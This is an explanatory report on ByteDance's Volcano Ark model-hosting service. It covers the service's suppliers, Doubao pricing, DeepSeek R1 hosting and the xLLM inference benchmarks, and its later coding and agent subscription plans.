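# Volcano Ark: how ByteDance's cloud sells other Chinese companies' AI models

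## The 2023 launch with seven outside suppliers, and the arrival of Doubao

Volcano Ark (in Chinese, Huoshan Fangzhou) is an online service that sells businesses and developers access to large AI models. It is run by Volcano Engine, also written Volcengine, the cloud computing business of ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok. When Ark opened in June 2023, it offered only other organisations' models. ByteDance later made its own Doubao family of models the centre of the service, and went on to host models from some of Doubao's strongest Chinese rivals, including DeepSeek, Zhipu, Moonshot and MiniMax. ByteDance therefore competes with companies whose models it sells, and this has shaped much of Ark's history.

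### A latecomer to the cloud

Cloud companies rent out computers, storage and software over the internet. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu had long been in the business when ByteDance joined them. ByteDance launched the Volcano Engine brand in 2021, according to Caixin's *ByteDance's Cloud Unit Lures AI Ventures With New Products* (2023). Volcano Engine began serving outside customers in May of that year, according to a person at a leading cloud company in 扬帆出海's *火山引擎攻势凶猛,用AI把云重做一遍*, a repost of an article from the business magazine Caijing.

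ByteDance already needed an enormous number of machines to run its apps, and renting some of them out helped spread the cost. Winning customers for ordinary cloud services was harder. In *Volcano Engine bets better models, not lower prices, will decide the MaaS*, Cheng writes that the Chinese cloud market had become saturated after more than a decade of growth, and that Volcano Engine, a latecomer, relied on AI to enter it. According to the Caijing article, Volcano Engine's revenue had passed 11 billion yuan (about $1.5 billion) by 2024, but it still trailed the leading group.

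### How renting a model works

Ark sells what the industry calls model-as-a-service, or MaaS, in which the model runs on the provider's machines and the customer pays for use. Suppose a retailer wants a program that answers shoppers' questions about late parcels. Its developer opens an account and receives a key, a secret string that identifies the account to charge, and an endpoint ID, which identifies the chosen model. CloudWeGo's *ChatModel*, a guide for programmers, shows how the program then sends Ark messages containing a standing instruction about how to behave, followed by the shopper's question. The program can also attach settings, such as a maximum length for the answer.

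Ark's software splits the text into tokens, which are often parts of words. The model reads these and produces its answer in tokens, which the software turns back into text. Running a trained model this way is called inference. The program can wait for the full answer or show it as it arrives. Ark also returns the number of tokens in the prompt and in the reply.

Those token counts determine the bill. Huawei Cloud's *ModelArts Studio (MaaS) Text Dialog Model* gives the usual formula, which is input tokens times the input price plus output tokens times the output price. Output tokens generally cost more. China Telecom's cloud, CTyun, lists one DeepSeek model at 2 yuan per million input tokens and 8 yuan per million output tokens. At those rates, a request with 3,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens costs 0.006 plus 0.004 yuan, or 0.01 yuan, so the short reply accounts for two fifths of the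 total. CTyun also warns that different models may split the same text into different numbers of tokens, so their list prices are only roughly comparable.

A customer can also pay to fine-tune a model, which means training it further on the customer's own examples, such as a retailer's past conversations with shoppers. The training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. Some developers publish their weights under a licence, and any cloud company can download and host these open-weight models on the licence's terms. To host a closed model, a cloud company needs the developer's agreement, and the developer has to trust the company with the weights.

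### The launch of 28 June 2023

Volcano Engine presented Ark at a technology summit it organised with Nvidia, the American company whose chips run most large models. *ByteDance Launches Volcano Ark to Combine ChatGPT-Like LLMs* (Lv, 2023) dates the press conference to 28 June. The platform offered inference, fine-tuning and evaluation tools, which compare how well different models do a customer's task.

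TechNode named all seven suppliers. Five were companies: Baichuan, founded by Wang Xiaochuan, who also founded the search company Sogou; Zhipu AI, backed by Tsinghua University; MiniMax; Mobvoi, in which Google had invested; and Langboat. The other two were research groups, Fudan University's MOSS team and the International Digital Economy Academy.

Zou (2023) reported in *Bytedance Launches AI Cloud Service Platform Volcano Ark* that customers could join the test only by invitation, and that the first came from finance, the car industry and retail. More than a dozen of ByteDance's own business teams had also tried the platform, including those behind the office assistant in its workplace software Lark, customer service for TikTok's online shopping, and automatic marketing copy in the video editor CapCut.

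Tencent, like Volcano Engine, was trying to become a marketplace, and had announced a store for large models earlier the same month. Alibaba and Baidu had instead built their own models first and then sold access to them.

### Why ByteDance sold other companies' models

On 18 April 2023, ten weeks before the launch, Volcano Engine's president, Tan Dai, told the news service Yicai that the business would not develop its own large model but would supply computing power and related services to companies that were building them, according to *ByteDance's Cloud Computing Unit Volcano Engine Says It Won't Develop Large AI* (Lv, 2023). Other media were reporting at the time that ByteDance had put together a team under the executive Zhu Wenjia to build a large model. The two accounts are compatible, because Tan spoke for the cloud business and Zhu worked elsewhere in the group. Pandaily's *ByteDance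 Introduces Large Language Model Platform* counted at least three model teams at ByteDance since the start of the year. Still, a start-up renting machines from Volcano Engine that April could easily have taken Tan's words as a promise that Volcano Engine would not compete with it.

Several of those start-ups already rented computers from Volcano Engine. Zou names Zhipu and MiniMax as customers, and Tan maintained that most of China's large-model companies trained on its machines. ByteDance had attracted them with prices below its competitors' by letting the cloud unit rent out idle computers from businesses such as TikTok, Pandaily reported. Chips were scarce because American export restrictions had cut off the supply of the best Nvidia processors, but ByteDance was one of the few Chinese companies with more than 10,000 Nvidia chips. It had ordered over $1 billion worth in 2023.

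Training, however, brings in uneven income. A developer needs thousands of chips for weeks or months, then perhaps far fewer until the next model. Demand for inference lasts as long as people use the model. Tan said that in April and May most of the demand for training had come from model makers in a hurry, and that manufacturers, banks and retailers had since begun asking what large models could do for their marketing and customer service. Ark was meant to connect the two groups. Tan thought companies that trained on Volcano Engine had strong reasons to run their finished models there too.

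He also predicted that no small group of models would dominate the market and that a typical business would use several. He argued that the most capable models cost too much for simple jobs, and that different industries would need models of different sizes with different training data. Wu Di, who headed Volcano Engine's algorithm work, similarly advised customers to compare models on each task and choose the one that gave the best value. Volcano Engine had no leading model of its own, so it had an obvious interest in this forecast. The point about cost is still sound, since a shop seldom needs the strongest model to answer enquiries about parcels.

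The suppliers could expect to reach banks and carmakers without building their own sales force and data centre. Customers could test seven suppliers' models in one place. Volcano Engine would have something to sell immediately, more work for its chips, and a way to meet corporate buyers who might later rent other services. None of the launch reports by TechNode, Zou, Lv and Pandaily gives a revenue share or a fee, so it is unclear whether the suppliers earned significant income from Ark or mainly gained exposure.

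### From Skylark to Doubao

Tan's position had already shifted by the day of the launch. He said that if ByteDance's internal teams built good models, Ark was likely to offer those to the public too. The first candidate, ByteDance's Yunque (Skylark in English), appeared within weeks. On 31 August 2023 the Chinese authorities cleared a first group of large language models for public release. Yicai Global's *Baidu, SenseTime, ByteDance Among First Eight to Open Public Access to LLMs* lists Yunque alongside models from Zhipu and MiniMax, and adds that the public could already register to use Baichuan's. Three of Ark's suppliers thus gained permission to serve the public on the same day as ByteDance.

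Skylark was on sale through Ark by the following winter. Volcano Engine (2024) published instructions for calling a version named Skylark2-pro-32k on 16 January. Most of the press first noticed ByteDance as a seller of models four months later, at a launch on 15 May 2024, when the company renamed the family Doubao and presented nine models.

The price drew more attention than the models did. Tan announced that Doubao Pro, the main model for businesses, would cost 0.0008 yuan per 1,000 tokens, and he put the going rate for comparable models at 0.12 yuan, according to Pandaily's *ByteDance Released DouBao Large Model*. That rate is 150 times as high, which is the source of the claim that Doubao was 99.3% cheaper than the industry average. Some English reports printed the wrong unit. AsianFin gave the rival price correctly as 12 Chinese cents but gave the Doubao price as 0.0008 cents, which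 is a hundred times too low. The figure in yuan agrees with TechNode's *ByteDance surprises AI rivals with ultra low cost Doubao model* (2024), which reported that one yuan would buy 1.25 million tokens.

The average of 0.12 yuan is more questionable than the unit. It was Tan's own figure, and two prices from the same month were far below it. One was OpenAI's price for GPT-4o, then its newest model. The other was Alibaba's price for Qwen-Long before 21 May, when Alibaba cut it in response to Doubao, as Yicai Global's *Alibaba Cloud Slashes Main AI Model Price by 97% to World's Lowest* reported.

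| Model or benchmark, May 2024 | Yuan per 1,000 tokens | Tokens for one yuan | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tan's industry average | 0.12 | about 8,300 | Pandaily |
| GPT-4o, input | about 0.036 | about 28,000 | TechNode, converted from $5 per million |
| Qwen-Long, input, before the cut | 0.02 | 50,000 | Yicai Global |
| Doubao Pro | 0.0008 | 1.25 million | TechNode |
| Qwen-Long, input, after the cut | 0.0005 | 2 million | Yicai Global |

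Doubao's price was one twenty-fifth of Alibaba's old price, a drastic cut but far short of 150-fold. The South China Morning Post also reported the price as "as low as" 0.0008 yuan for a 1,000-token prompt. That was therefore the minimum price, and it applied to the text a customer sends in, which is usually the cheaper part of the bill.

Tan has given two explanations for the low prices. In 2024 he credited the model's structure and a way of sharing machines between different kinds of work, and added that heavy use lowers the cost of each answer. Two years later he told the interviewer in Cheng's article that prices fell "because models were only worth that much at the time". Both can be true, because the first explains how ByteDance could charge so little and the second explains why it had to. A Volcano Engine engineer told Caijing in 2025 that the company earned a gross margin above 50%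 on inference. The same article reported that the price cuts had pushed some competitors into selling at a loss.

Nearly every large Chinese cloud company then cut its prices too, and use rose sharply. The research firm IDC, cited in the Caijing article, estimated that daily use of large models on China's public clouds rose from 96.3 billion tokens in June 2024 to 952.2 billion that December. It estimated Volcano Engine's share of the year's total at 46.4%. ByteDance's own count for Doubao in May 2024, 120 billion tokens a day, is higher than IDC's figure for the entire market a month later, so the two must measure different things. ByteDance had by then built Doubao into more than 50 of its own businesses, which may account for much of the difference.

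### What became of the first suppliers

Of the seven original suppliers, only Zhipu can be clearly traced through Ark's technical documents into mid-2024. Volcano Engine's *ChatGLM-130B API调用指南* (2023), a guide to calling Zhipu's model, went online on 18 July 2023, three weeks after the launch. Its last update is dated 1 April 2024. This is limited evidence that the product was still live, because the guide to Skylark has an update time just one second later, and a bulk edit of the whole manual would explain both.

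A later table of Ark's programming functions lists Doubao, Zhipu's GLM3, two open-weight foreign models (Mistral from France and Llama 3 from the United States), and Moonshot-v1. The table is undated, but it includes a Doubao version numbered 240615, which points to June 2024 or after. Moonshot AI, the Beijing start-up behind the Kimi chatbot, had not been among the original seven suppliers. The English text of CloudWeGo's guide also offers Moonshot's model, under the name "Shadow Moon", a mistranslation of the company's Chinese name.

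Baichuan, MiniMax, Mobvoi, Langboat, the MOSS team and the International Digital Economy Academy do not appear in the table, but Volcano Engine may not have dropped them. A migration guide from Volcano Engine shows that Ark replaced its first programming interface with a new one at a different web address, and older models may have remained on the old one until customers stopped calling them. It is not known when the closed models of 2023 left the platform. For Moonshot-v1, the only firm date is 31 August 2026, when Moonshot retired the series from its own service, according to Kimi's *Platform changelog*. Ark may have stopped offering it well before then.

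Volcano Engine's *DeepSeek R1 模型部署快速指南*, written after DeepSeek's models reached the platform in 2025, still describes the company as an open provider of both Doubao and open-source models. Ark's record supports that description. It admitted Moonshot, whose Kimi chatbot competed directly with ByteDance's Doubao app, when Volcano Engine already had its own model to sell. In the 2024 table, Moonshot's model had full support for calling outside tools, which Doubao supported only in part. Moonshot's and Zhipu's models lacked some other options that Doubao had, such as reporting the probability of each token in an answer, but such gaps can reflect a developer's choice as easily as the host's.

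Hosting outside models does not make a platform neutral if it has a stake in which model its customers pick. Volcano Engine could be called neutral for a few months at most, between the launch and Skylark's arrival on Ark, and even then its parent was building a competing model that Tan had openly said it might sell. From May 2024, every outside model was offered alongside a ByteDance model, whose price the company could set using its own knowledge of what the machines cost to run. By 2026 ByteDance's stake had become very large. When asked which models were driving the rental business's growth that year, Tan said that Seedance, ByteDance's video generator, made up more than half.

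## Hosting DeepSeek V3 and R1 in February 2025

Doubao was well established on Ark when, in January 2025, Chinese businesses suddenly wanted models from DeepSeek, a Hangzhou start-up. DeepSeek had published a general-purpose model called V3 in December 2024 and followed it on 20 January with R1, a reasoning model, which writes out its working before it answers. By 27 January DeepSeek's app led the free download charts of Apple's app stores in China and the United States, according to Chen and Zheng's *Tencent, ByteDance, Other Chinese Tech Giants Embrace DeepSeek* (2025).

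### Five clouds in four days

China's cloud companies began hosting the two models during the Lunar New Year holiday. Huawei Cloud came first, on 1 February, together with SiliconFlow, a Beijing start-up that runs other developers' models. Jiang reported in the South China Morning Post that their service used Huawei's Ascend chips, and that Huawei said it matched the performance of the best foreign processors. Tencent Cloud followed on 2 February, according to Pandaily's *Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent and Other Platforms Launch DeepSeek*, and offered the full range of DeepSeek models two days later. Baidu and Alibaba announced their versions on 3 February. Volcano Engine, the last of the five cloud companies, announced V3 and R1 on 4 February.

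Its engineers had probably started earlier. A sample web address in Volcano Engine's guide to deploying R1 contains the digits 20250202183843, which look like a time stamp from the evening of 2 February. The model at that address was a smaller one derived from R1. According to the guide, customers could call the full R1 through Ark, run their own copy on Volcano Engine's machine learning platform, or rent bare servers and do everything themselves.

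### A licence in place of a contract

The clouds could move this fast because none of them had to negotiate. DeepSeek released R1's code and weights under the MIT License, a standard licence that lets anyone copy, change and sell the material, without warranty, as long as copies keep the copyright notice and licence text. Geopolitechs' *DeepSeek Launches Next-Generation Model on Par with OpenAI-o1 Official Version* translates the Chinese announcement, in which DeepSeek said that commercial users did not need to apply. DeepSeek had previously used its own licence but had concluded that non-standard terms gave developers extra work.

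V3 was still under the older arrangement, in which the MIT License covered the code and DeepSeek's own licence covered the model, as a contributor to the Open Source Initiative's forum noted in *DeepSeek-R1: does it conform to OSAID?*. DeepSeek's licence permitted commercial use but prohibited certain purposes, so a cloud company could also host V3 without a separate agreement.

In 2023, Ark had needed Zhipu's consent to sell Zhipu's closed model. ByteDance didn't need DeepSeek's consent to sell R1, and the licence gave DeepSeek no share of the revenue. All five clouds could download the same weights, so they had to compete mainly on price, speed and reliability.

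### Why users left DeepSeek's own service

DeepSeek could not keep up with its new users, and TechNode also reported cyberattacks on the company on 28 January. *Ways to Access DeepSeek Reliably* (2025), posted on 9 February, says that both the website and the API had been unreliable since the holiday. It quotes the message "Servers are busy, please try again later" and suggests connecting through a foreign proxy or using Perplexity, an American search service that ran R1 on its own machines in the United States.

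R1 also needs a lot of computing for each answer, because its reasoning counts as output. Volcano Engine's *veMLP xLLM 推理引擎PD分离部署DeepSeek R1,最高吞吐提升5倍* (2025) includes a sample request for a three-day Beijing itinerary, with the reply capped at 800 tokens. R1 used 758 tokens on reasoning, which covered the Forbidden City's Monday closure and the long drive to the Great Wall, and reached the cap just after writing the heading for day one.

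Even a large company could run short of machines. Tencent began testing R1 for searches inside WeChat on 16 February but moved the work to Yuanbao, its separate chatbot, a day later because of the load, according to the AI-generated digest of Caixin Global's *DeepSeek Sets Up Race for Chinese Dominance in AI* (2025). ByteDance had a large stock of Nvidia chips, so it was better placed than most to serve the demand that DeepSeek could not meet.

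### Ark's opening terms

The most detailed accounts of Ark's first offer come from users who attached personal invitation links, and so may have had something to gain. According to *Volcengine DeepSeek R1 Full-Featured API Free Usage Guide* (2025), dated 20 February, new customers received 500,000 free tokens for each model and a 15-yuan voucher. The rate limit was 30,000 requests and 5 million tokens a minute. Customers had to verify their real names.

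The free allowance would cover 100 requests, each with 3,500 tokens of input and 1,500 of output. *Volcengine Offers 3.75 Million Free DeepSeek R1 Tokens via Invitation* values the voucher at about 3.75 million further tokens. This figure uses DeepSeek's own price for R1 input, 4 yuan per million tokens, and ignores the higher price of output. At DeepSeek's output price of 16 yuan per million, each request would cost 0.038 yuan (0.014 for input and 0.024 for output), so the voucher would pay for about 395 requests, or just under 2 million tokens.

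Ark's actual price for R1 is harder to establish. The February guide gives the same price as DeepSeek's, but also states that 1 yuan buys another 500,000 tokens, which is only 2 yuan per million. An April 2025 copy of TensorChord's *DeepSeek API Arena* lists Ark at 2 yuan for input and 8 for output, compared with 4 and 16 for DeepSeek, but does not name the model in Ark's row. Those figures might reflect a half-price promotion for R1 or the price of the cheaper V3. One reseller's listing, *deepseek-v3-huoshan* (2025), priced Ark's copy of V3 at $0.30 and $1.20 per million tokens, roughly 2 and 9 yuan. It is dated 5 February, the day after Volcano Engine's announcement.

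R1's regular rate on Ark appears to have been 4 yuan for input and 16 for output, based on a price comparison from June 2025. That month, Volcano Engine launched Doubao 1.6 at 0.8 yuan for input and 8 for output on prompts of up to 32,000 tokens, and said its combined cost was a third of R1's (Zhou, 2025). If R1 had cost 2 and 8 yuan, Doubao's combined cost would have been at least 40% of R1's, whatever the mix of input and output. This assumes that Volcano Engine was comparing Doubao with R1 at Ark's own regular price. Either way, a customer who had come to Ark for R1 in February could by summer switch to a cheaper ByteDance model without opening a new account.

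Competitors offered discounts too. Chen and Zheng reported that Baidu charged half of DeepSeek's official price for R1, and DIGITIMES reported that Baidu let customers test the models free until 18 February. Tencent and Alibaba also had free periods. Chen and Zheng give DeepSeek's input price as 1 yuan per million tokens, but TensorChord's list shows that this was the reduced rate for text that DeepSeek had already processed and stored.

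Ark's rate limits may have mattered more than a price difference of a yuan or two to a business with heavy traffic. Ark reportedly allowed 30,000 requests and 5 million tokens a minute. At 5,000 tokens per request, a customer would reach the token limit after 1,000 requests. Alibaba Cloud's help page for R1 listed limits of 15,000 requests and 1.2 million tokens a minute in 2026, enough for 240 requests of that size. SiliconFlow (2025) had matched Ark's reported limits by 29 May, when it put an updated R1 on sale, so any lead Ark had over that company lasted little more than three months.

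### How xLLM serves R1

To offer such limits, a host has to get as much work as possible out of each chip. Ark does this with xLLM, an inference engine its engineers wrote. R1 has 671 billion parameters, and its files take up about 700 gigabytes, far more than one chip can hold. Volcano Engine's guide recommends eight Nvidia Hopper chips with 96 gibibytes of memory each. Most developers rent R1 by the token because it needs so much hardware.

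A model answers a request in two stages, prefill and decode. In prefill, the chips process the prompt. The whole text is already available, so they can work on thousands of tokens at once, and the speed of this stage is limited by how fast they can calculate. They also store intermediate results for every token, called the key-value cache, so that the model does not have to process the prompt again for each new token. In decode, the model generates the answer one token at a time, because each token depends on those before it. Each step requires comparatively little arithmetic, but the chips have to fetch weights and cached results from memory, so the speed of this stage is limited by the speed of the memory. Inference engines therefore advance many customers' answers in the same step, so that the answers share each fetch of the weights.

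If the same chips do both jobs, a long new prompt can hold up answers that are already under way. xLLM can assign prefill and decode to different chips. In an engine of this kind, a request passes through the following steps:

1. A prefill server reads the prompt, fills the cache and produces the first token.
2. The server sends the cache across the network to a decode server.
3. The decode server adds the request to the batch it is working on and writes one more token at each step.
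4. The customer receives the tokens as they appear, until the model produces an end marker or the answer reaches its maximum length.

The operator can then add prefill servers when prompts get longer and decode servers when answers get longer. However, moving the cache takes time, each group needs its own copy of the weights, and one group can sit idle while requests queue for the other. Volcano Engine's smallest version of this setup required two servers with eight chips each.

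At the start of February, the split was not ready for customers who wanted their own copy of R1. The deployment guide said it would be available within a month and recommended SGLang, an open-source engine, until then. On 20 February, Volcano Engine released a preview of xLLM to approved customers on its machine learning platform and said this gave them the same R1 service that ran on Ark.

### Volcano Engine's own test

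With the release, Volcano Engine published a comparison of xLLM and SGLang on 16 Hopper chips. The two measurements that matter most to users are time to first token, which is the delay between sending a request and seeing the start of the reply, and time per output token, which is the average gap between later tokens. The total wait is roughly the time to first token plus the time per output token multiplied by the number of output tokens.

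The rows below are for prompts of 3,500 tokens and answers of 1,500. Total speed counts input and output tokens together.

| Engine | Requests at once | Total tokens per second | Time to first token | Time per output token | Whole answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| xLLM | 1 | 209 | 0.53 s | 15.6 ms | 24 s |
| xLLM | 8 | 950 | 1.07 s | 26.5 ms | 41 s |
| xLLM | 16 | 1,829 | 1.79 s | 26.9 ms | 42 s |
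| SGLang 0.4.3 | 8 | 496 | 1.14 s | 50.6 ms | 77 s |
| SGLang 0.4.3 | 32 | 875 | 3.11 s | 115.8 ms | 177 s |
| SGLang 0.4.2, tuned by Volcano Engine | 128 | 1,766 | 70.6 s | 178.6 ms | 338 s |

With eight requests at once, each xLLM answer took 1.07 + 1,500 × 0.0265 seconds, or about 41 seconds. SGLang came closest to that total speed with 32 requests at once, and each of its answers took 3.1 + 1,500 × 0.116 seconds, or about 177 seconds. Comparing 8 requests with 32 is fair because both engines were finishing about 11 answers a minute. If requests arrive at that rate, the slower engine has more of them in progress. With eight requests on each engine, the gap is smaller: xLLM took 41 seconds and SGLang took 77, and the first token arrived almost equally soon.

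At this length, the highest total speed measured for each engine was about 1,800 tokens a second. But SGLang needed 128 simultaneous requests to reach that speed, and each customer waited more than five and a half minutes. Volcano Engine stopped testing xLLM at 16 requests, when xLLM's total speed was still rising steeply, so its maximum may have been higher.

Volcano Engine's written summary is less reliable than its table. The summary puts xLLM's time to first token 42% below SGLang's at similar total speed, but the table shows 65%. For prompts of 2,500 tokens, Volcano Engine appears to have swapped two results in the summary, which lists a 50% improvement for the first token and 21% for later ones, while the table lists 21% and 48%. The fivefold gain in the title depends on strict limits of 600 milliseconds for the first token and 30 for later ones. For the shorter prompts, xLLM met these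 limits with four requests at once and SGLang with only one. At these loads, which left the machines nearly empty, xLLM reached 476 tokens a second and SGLang 89, a ratio of 5.4 to 1.

The test also cannot separate the effect of the split from the rest of xLLM. Volcano Engine's launch command for SGLang spread a single copy of R1 over all 16 chips in two servers, and both jobs shared those chips. A better SGLang setup might have narrowed the gap.

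These numbers give a sense of how much hardware Ark's rate limit would require. At 1,829 tokens a second, 16 chips handle about 110,000 tokens a minute. One customer using the full 5 million tokens a minute would occupy about 46 groups of 16, or about 730 chips. Ark's installation may well have been more efficient than the test machines, but Volcano Engine can hardly have reserved that much hardware for everyone who signed up. The limit capped use, and it worked as long as few customers came near it.

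Hardware and software have since become much faster. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 · GPU 对比* lists Nvidia's newer B300 chip at 4,073 tokens a second when each user receives 39 a second. xLLM's 16 Hopper chips each produced 114 tokens a second at a similar speed per user. The two tests are only loosely comparable because SemiAnalysis used prompts and answers of about 1,000 tokens.

### Tests by outsiders

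Several organisations compared DeepSeek hosts that spring. *Which Cloud Platform Delivers the Fastest DeepSeek‑R1 API?*, by Volcano Engine Developer Services, collects results favourable to Volcano Engine, and the team had an obvious interest in choosing them. The republished version does not identify who paid for the tests and gives few details of how the testers ran them.

In the speed test, Ark's first token arrived after 0.712 seconds, almost the same as SiliconFlow's 0.714. Alibaba took 1.262 seconds and DeepSeek's own service took 7.753. Ark then wrote 68 tokens a second, DeepSeek about 37 and Alibaba about 12. With these delays and speeds, an answer of 1,500 tokens would take roughly 23 seconds on Ark, 48 on DeepSeek and 128 on Alibaba. Ark's result is plausible, since xLLM wrote 64 tokens a second in Volcano Engine's own test when handling a single request. It also suggests that Ark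 was lightly loaded during the speed test, or was running on a better installation than the 16 test chips.

There is less evidence on reliability. The China Software Testing Center took hourly samples from 9:30 to 17:30 and found most hosts' delays below two seconds, apart from a jump at SiliconFlow at 14:00. Hourly samples can easily miss a ten-minute failure, and results from a single working day are a poor guide to the following week. The roundup also lists 38 simultaneous users for Ark and between two and five for SiliconFlow, Alibaba and Tencent. These figures probably show how many simultaneous requests one test account could run before the host slowed or refused it, since they are far too low for entire cloud platforms.

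A separate study by the Chinese benchmarking organisation SuperCLUE, which tested R1 through 18 websites, was less favourable to Chinese hosts in general. Finadium's *ChinAI*, a summary of Jeffrey Ding's translation, reports that Perplexity, Together AI and Poe did better than SiliconFlow and Luchen. The summary does not mention Volcano Engine. Ding concluded that American companies might benefit more from R1 than Chinese companies.

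Ark was also not among the five hosts of the January 2025 version of R1 that Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, compared as of August 2026. Amazon was the fastest of the five, at 172.8 tokens a second. Artificial Analysis includes R1's reasoning time in Amazon's delay of 14.58 seconds, so that figure is not directly comparable with Ark's 0.712 seconds. Developers can make a like-for-like comparison with TensorChord's open tool, which sends requests to Ark and four other services and times the tokens.

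The accuracy scores are the weakest part of Volcano Engine's roundup. In one SuperCLUE test of mathematical reasoning, Ark scored 95%, SiliconFlow 94.74%, Microsoft 93.33% and Alibaba 70%. The top three percentages match 19 correct answers out of 20, 18 out of 19 and 14 out of 15. If SuperCLUE set 20 questions and scored each host only on those it answered, each of the top three made one mistake, and Ark led because it answered more questions.

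Another tester, AI Model Factory, gave Ark 83.33% on questions from AIME, an American mathematics competition, and gave DeepSeek's own service 73.33%. These percentages are consistent with 50 and 44 correct answers out of 60, a gap that chance could easily produce. Tencent's 58.33%, or 35 out of 60, is harder to explain by chance. Timeouts, a low limit on answer length, different sampling settings or a change to the model's weights could each have caused it.

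None of this could make Ark's R1 better at math than DeepSeek's, because both companies started from the same published weights. In Volcano Engine's own accuracy check, R1 running on xLLM answered 89.5% of 14,042 multiple-choice questions correctly, but the company published no SGLang score for comparison. xLLM required a specially packaged "Ark version" of the weights, and Volcano Engine did not explain how this version differed from DeepSeek's original.

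## One subscription for GLM, Kimi, MiniMax and DeepSeek models

The customers who came to Ark for DeepSeek in early 2025 paid by the token. That November, Volcano Engine began selling the Coding Plan, a monthly subscription for programmers, to which it later added models from Zhipu, Moonshot, MiniMax and DeepSeek. Zhipu, Moonshot and MiniMax also sell their own subscriptions, so Ark now competes with them for programmers' monthly fees.

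### What 40 yuan buys

Volcano Engine launched the plan on 11 November 2025, China's Singles' Day shopping festival, together with ByteDance's programming model Doubao-Seed-Code. The Star's *ByteDance unveils China’s most affordable AI coding agent* (2025) presents the price, 9.9 yuan for the first month and 40 yuan after that, as the fee for Doubao-Seed-Code alone.

A subscriber copies a key and a web address from Ark into a programming tool, then picks a model by name or chooses Auto to let Ark pick. All the models draw on one quota. Doubao-Seed-Code accepts requests in the format that the American company Anthropic uses for its own models, so teams that work in Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, have to change only a few lines, according to the Volcano Engine developer community's *手搓代码成过去式?*. Volcano Engine's documentation also covers OpenCode, OpenClaw and ByteDance's own code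 editor, TRAE.

jia.je's *AI Coding Plan*, a developer's running record of such subscriptions, gives the limits as of 22 November 2026. The Lite tier still costs 40 yuan a month and allows up to about 1,200 requests in five hours, 9,000 in a week and 18,000 in a month. Pro costs 200 yuan and allows five times as many.

One prompt usually takes several requests. Suppose a developer asks Claude Code why a shop's program shows the wrong delivery date. Claude Code sends the question to the model, and the model's reply names a file to open. Claude Code opens the file and sends its contents back with the whole conversation so far, which makes a second request. A search, an edit and a test run each add one more, for a total of five. At that rate, Lite covers 3,600 prompts a month. If each prompt takes 30 requests, Lite covers 600 prompts a month, and the developer reaches the five-hour limit after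 40.

Paying by the token would cost more for anyone who programs regularly, but less for an occasional user. According to estimates from OpenCode Go, a rival subscription, a request to one Kimi model contains about 1,050 new input tokens, 76,500 cached tokens (text the model has already processed) and 300 output tokens. Zhipu charges 8, 2 and 28 yuan per million tokens of each type, respectively, on its GLM-5.3 model, so a request of that size would cost about 0.17 yuan. Forty yuan would pay for roughly 235 requests, or between 8 and 47 prompts.

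The 18,000 requests are a maximum, because Volcano Engine deducts more than one request from the quota when a subscriber uses an expensive model. It describes the deduction for GLM-5.3 as high, and it recommended Moonshot's Kimi K3 only to Pro subscribers.

### The Agent Plan

On 7 May 2026 Volcano Engine launched a second subscription, the Agent Plan, which measures usage in tokens instead of requests. Programmer DD wrote in *Agent Plan vs Coding Plan* that the older plan covered daily programming but was not enough for work with images and other media. The Agent Plan adds image, video and speech models, web search, and a memory for long conversations, according to BestHub's *ByteDance’s Agent Plan Enhances Hermes Agent and Claude Code*. Its four tiers cost 40, 200, 500 and 1,000 yuan a month.

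Each tier includes a set number of Agent Fuel Points. Ark calculates the points a language model uses by multiplying the total input and output tokens by the model's coefficient and dividing by 10,000. The 40-yuan tier includes 20,000 points a month, enough for 200 million tokens at a coefficient of 1. The table shows what those points covered in late November 2026, with temporary discounts in brackets. The last column gives each developer's own price for new input, using the peak-hour price for DeepSeek. Moonshot's price comes from the copy it runs on Alibaba's cloud.

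| Model | Coefficient | Million tokens for 40 yuan | Developer's price, yuan per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 0.5 | 400 | 0.8 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro | 2.5 | 80 | – |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 2.5 (0.875) | 80 (229) | 2 |
| GLM-5.3 | 4.5 | 44 | 8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 5.5 | 36 | 9 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 7 (3.5) | 29 (57) | 13 |

Volcano Engine does not seem to have set high coefficients across the board for other companies' models to steer subscribers towards its own. For four of the five outside models, the normal coefficient is between 0.54 and 0.63 times the developer's own price. For DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash it is 1.25 times, but the discount brings it well below the others. In late November, the only discounted models apart from Auto came from DeepSeek or Moonshot. Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro still uses little more than half as many points as GLM-5.3. This may be because it is cheaper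 to run, or because ByteDance wants people to use it.

The formula has no lower rate for cached text, which makes up 90 to 95% of the tokens in jia.je's tests of AI-assisted programming. The GLM-5.3 request in the earlier example would use 35 points, so the cheapest tier would cover about 570 such requests a month. Those requests would cost about 97 yuan at Zhipu's token prices.

The image, video and speech models in the plan are all ByteDance's own. Subscribers need at least the 500-yuan tier to generate video with Seedance.

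### How quickly new models arrive

The earliest list of outside models, in BestHub's *One Subscription for All Top Chinese Coding Models*, includes GLM-4.7, Kimi K2.5, MiniMax-M2.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2. It probably dates from March or April 2026, after M2.5 arrived and before its successor did. GLM-5.1 followed on 22 April. A later list, in token-plan.pages.dev's *火山引擎方舟*, adds GLM-5.2, MiniMax-M3 and two versions of DeepSeek V4. GLM-5.3 arrived in August, and Kimi K2.7 Code was available by 1 September.

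The site jia.je gives both a release date and a Coding Plan arrival date for ten models. The release date is when the developer announced the model or added it to its own subscription. Many of the dates are when the site's author noticed the change, so the gap between a model's two dates may be off by a few days.

| Model | Release, 2026 | In the Coding Plan | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 18 March | 22 April | 35 |
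| GLM-5.1 | 27 March | 22 April | 26 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 21 April | 22 April | 1 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 1 June | 8 June | 7 |
| Kimi K3 | 16 July | 9 September | 55 |
| GLM-5.3 | 14 August | 14 August | 0 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 26 August | 29 August | 3 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 10 September | 23 September | 13 |
| Kimi K2.8 Preview | 12 September | 18 September | 6 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 24 October | 25 October | 1 |

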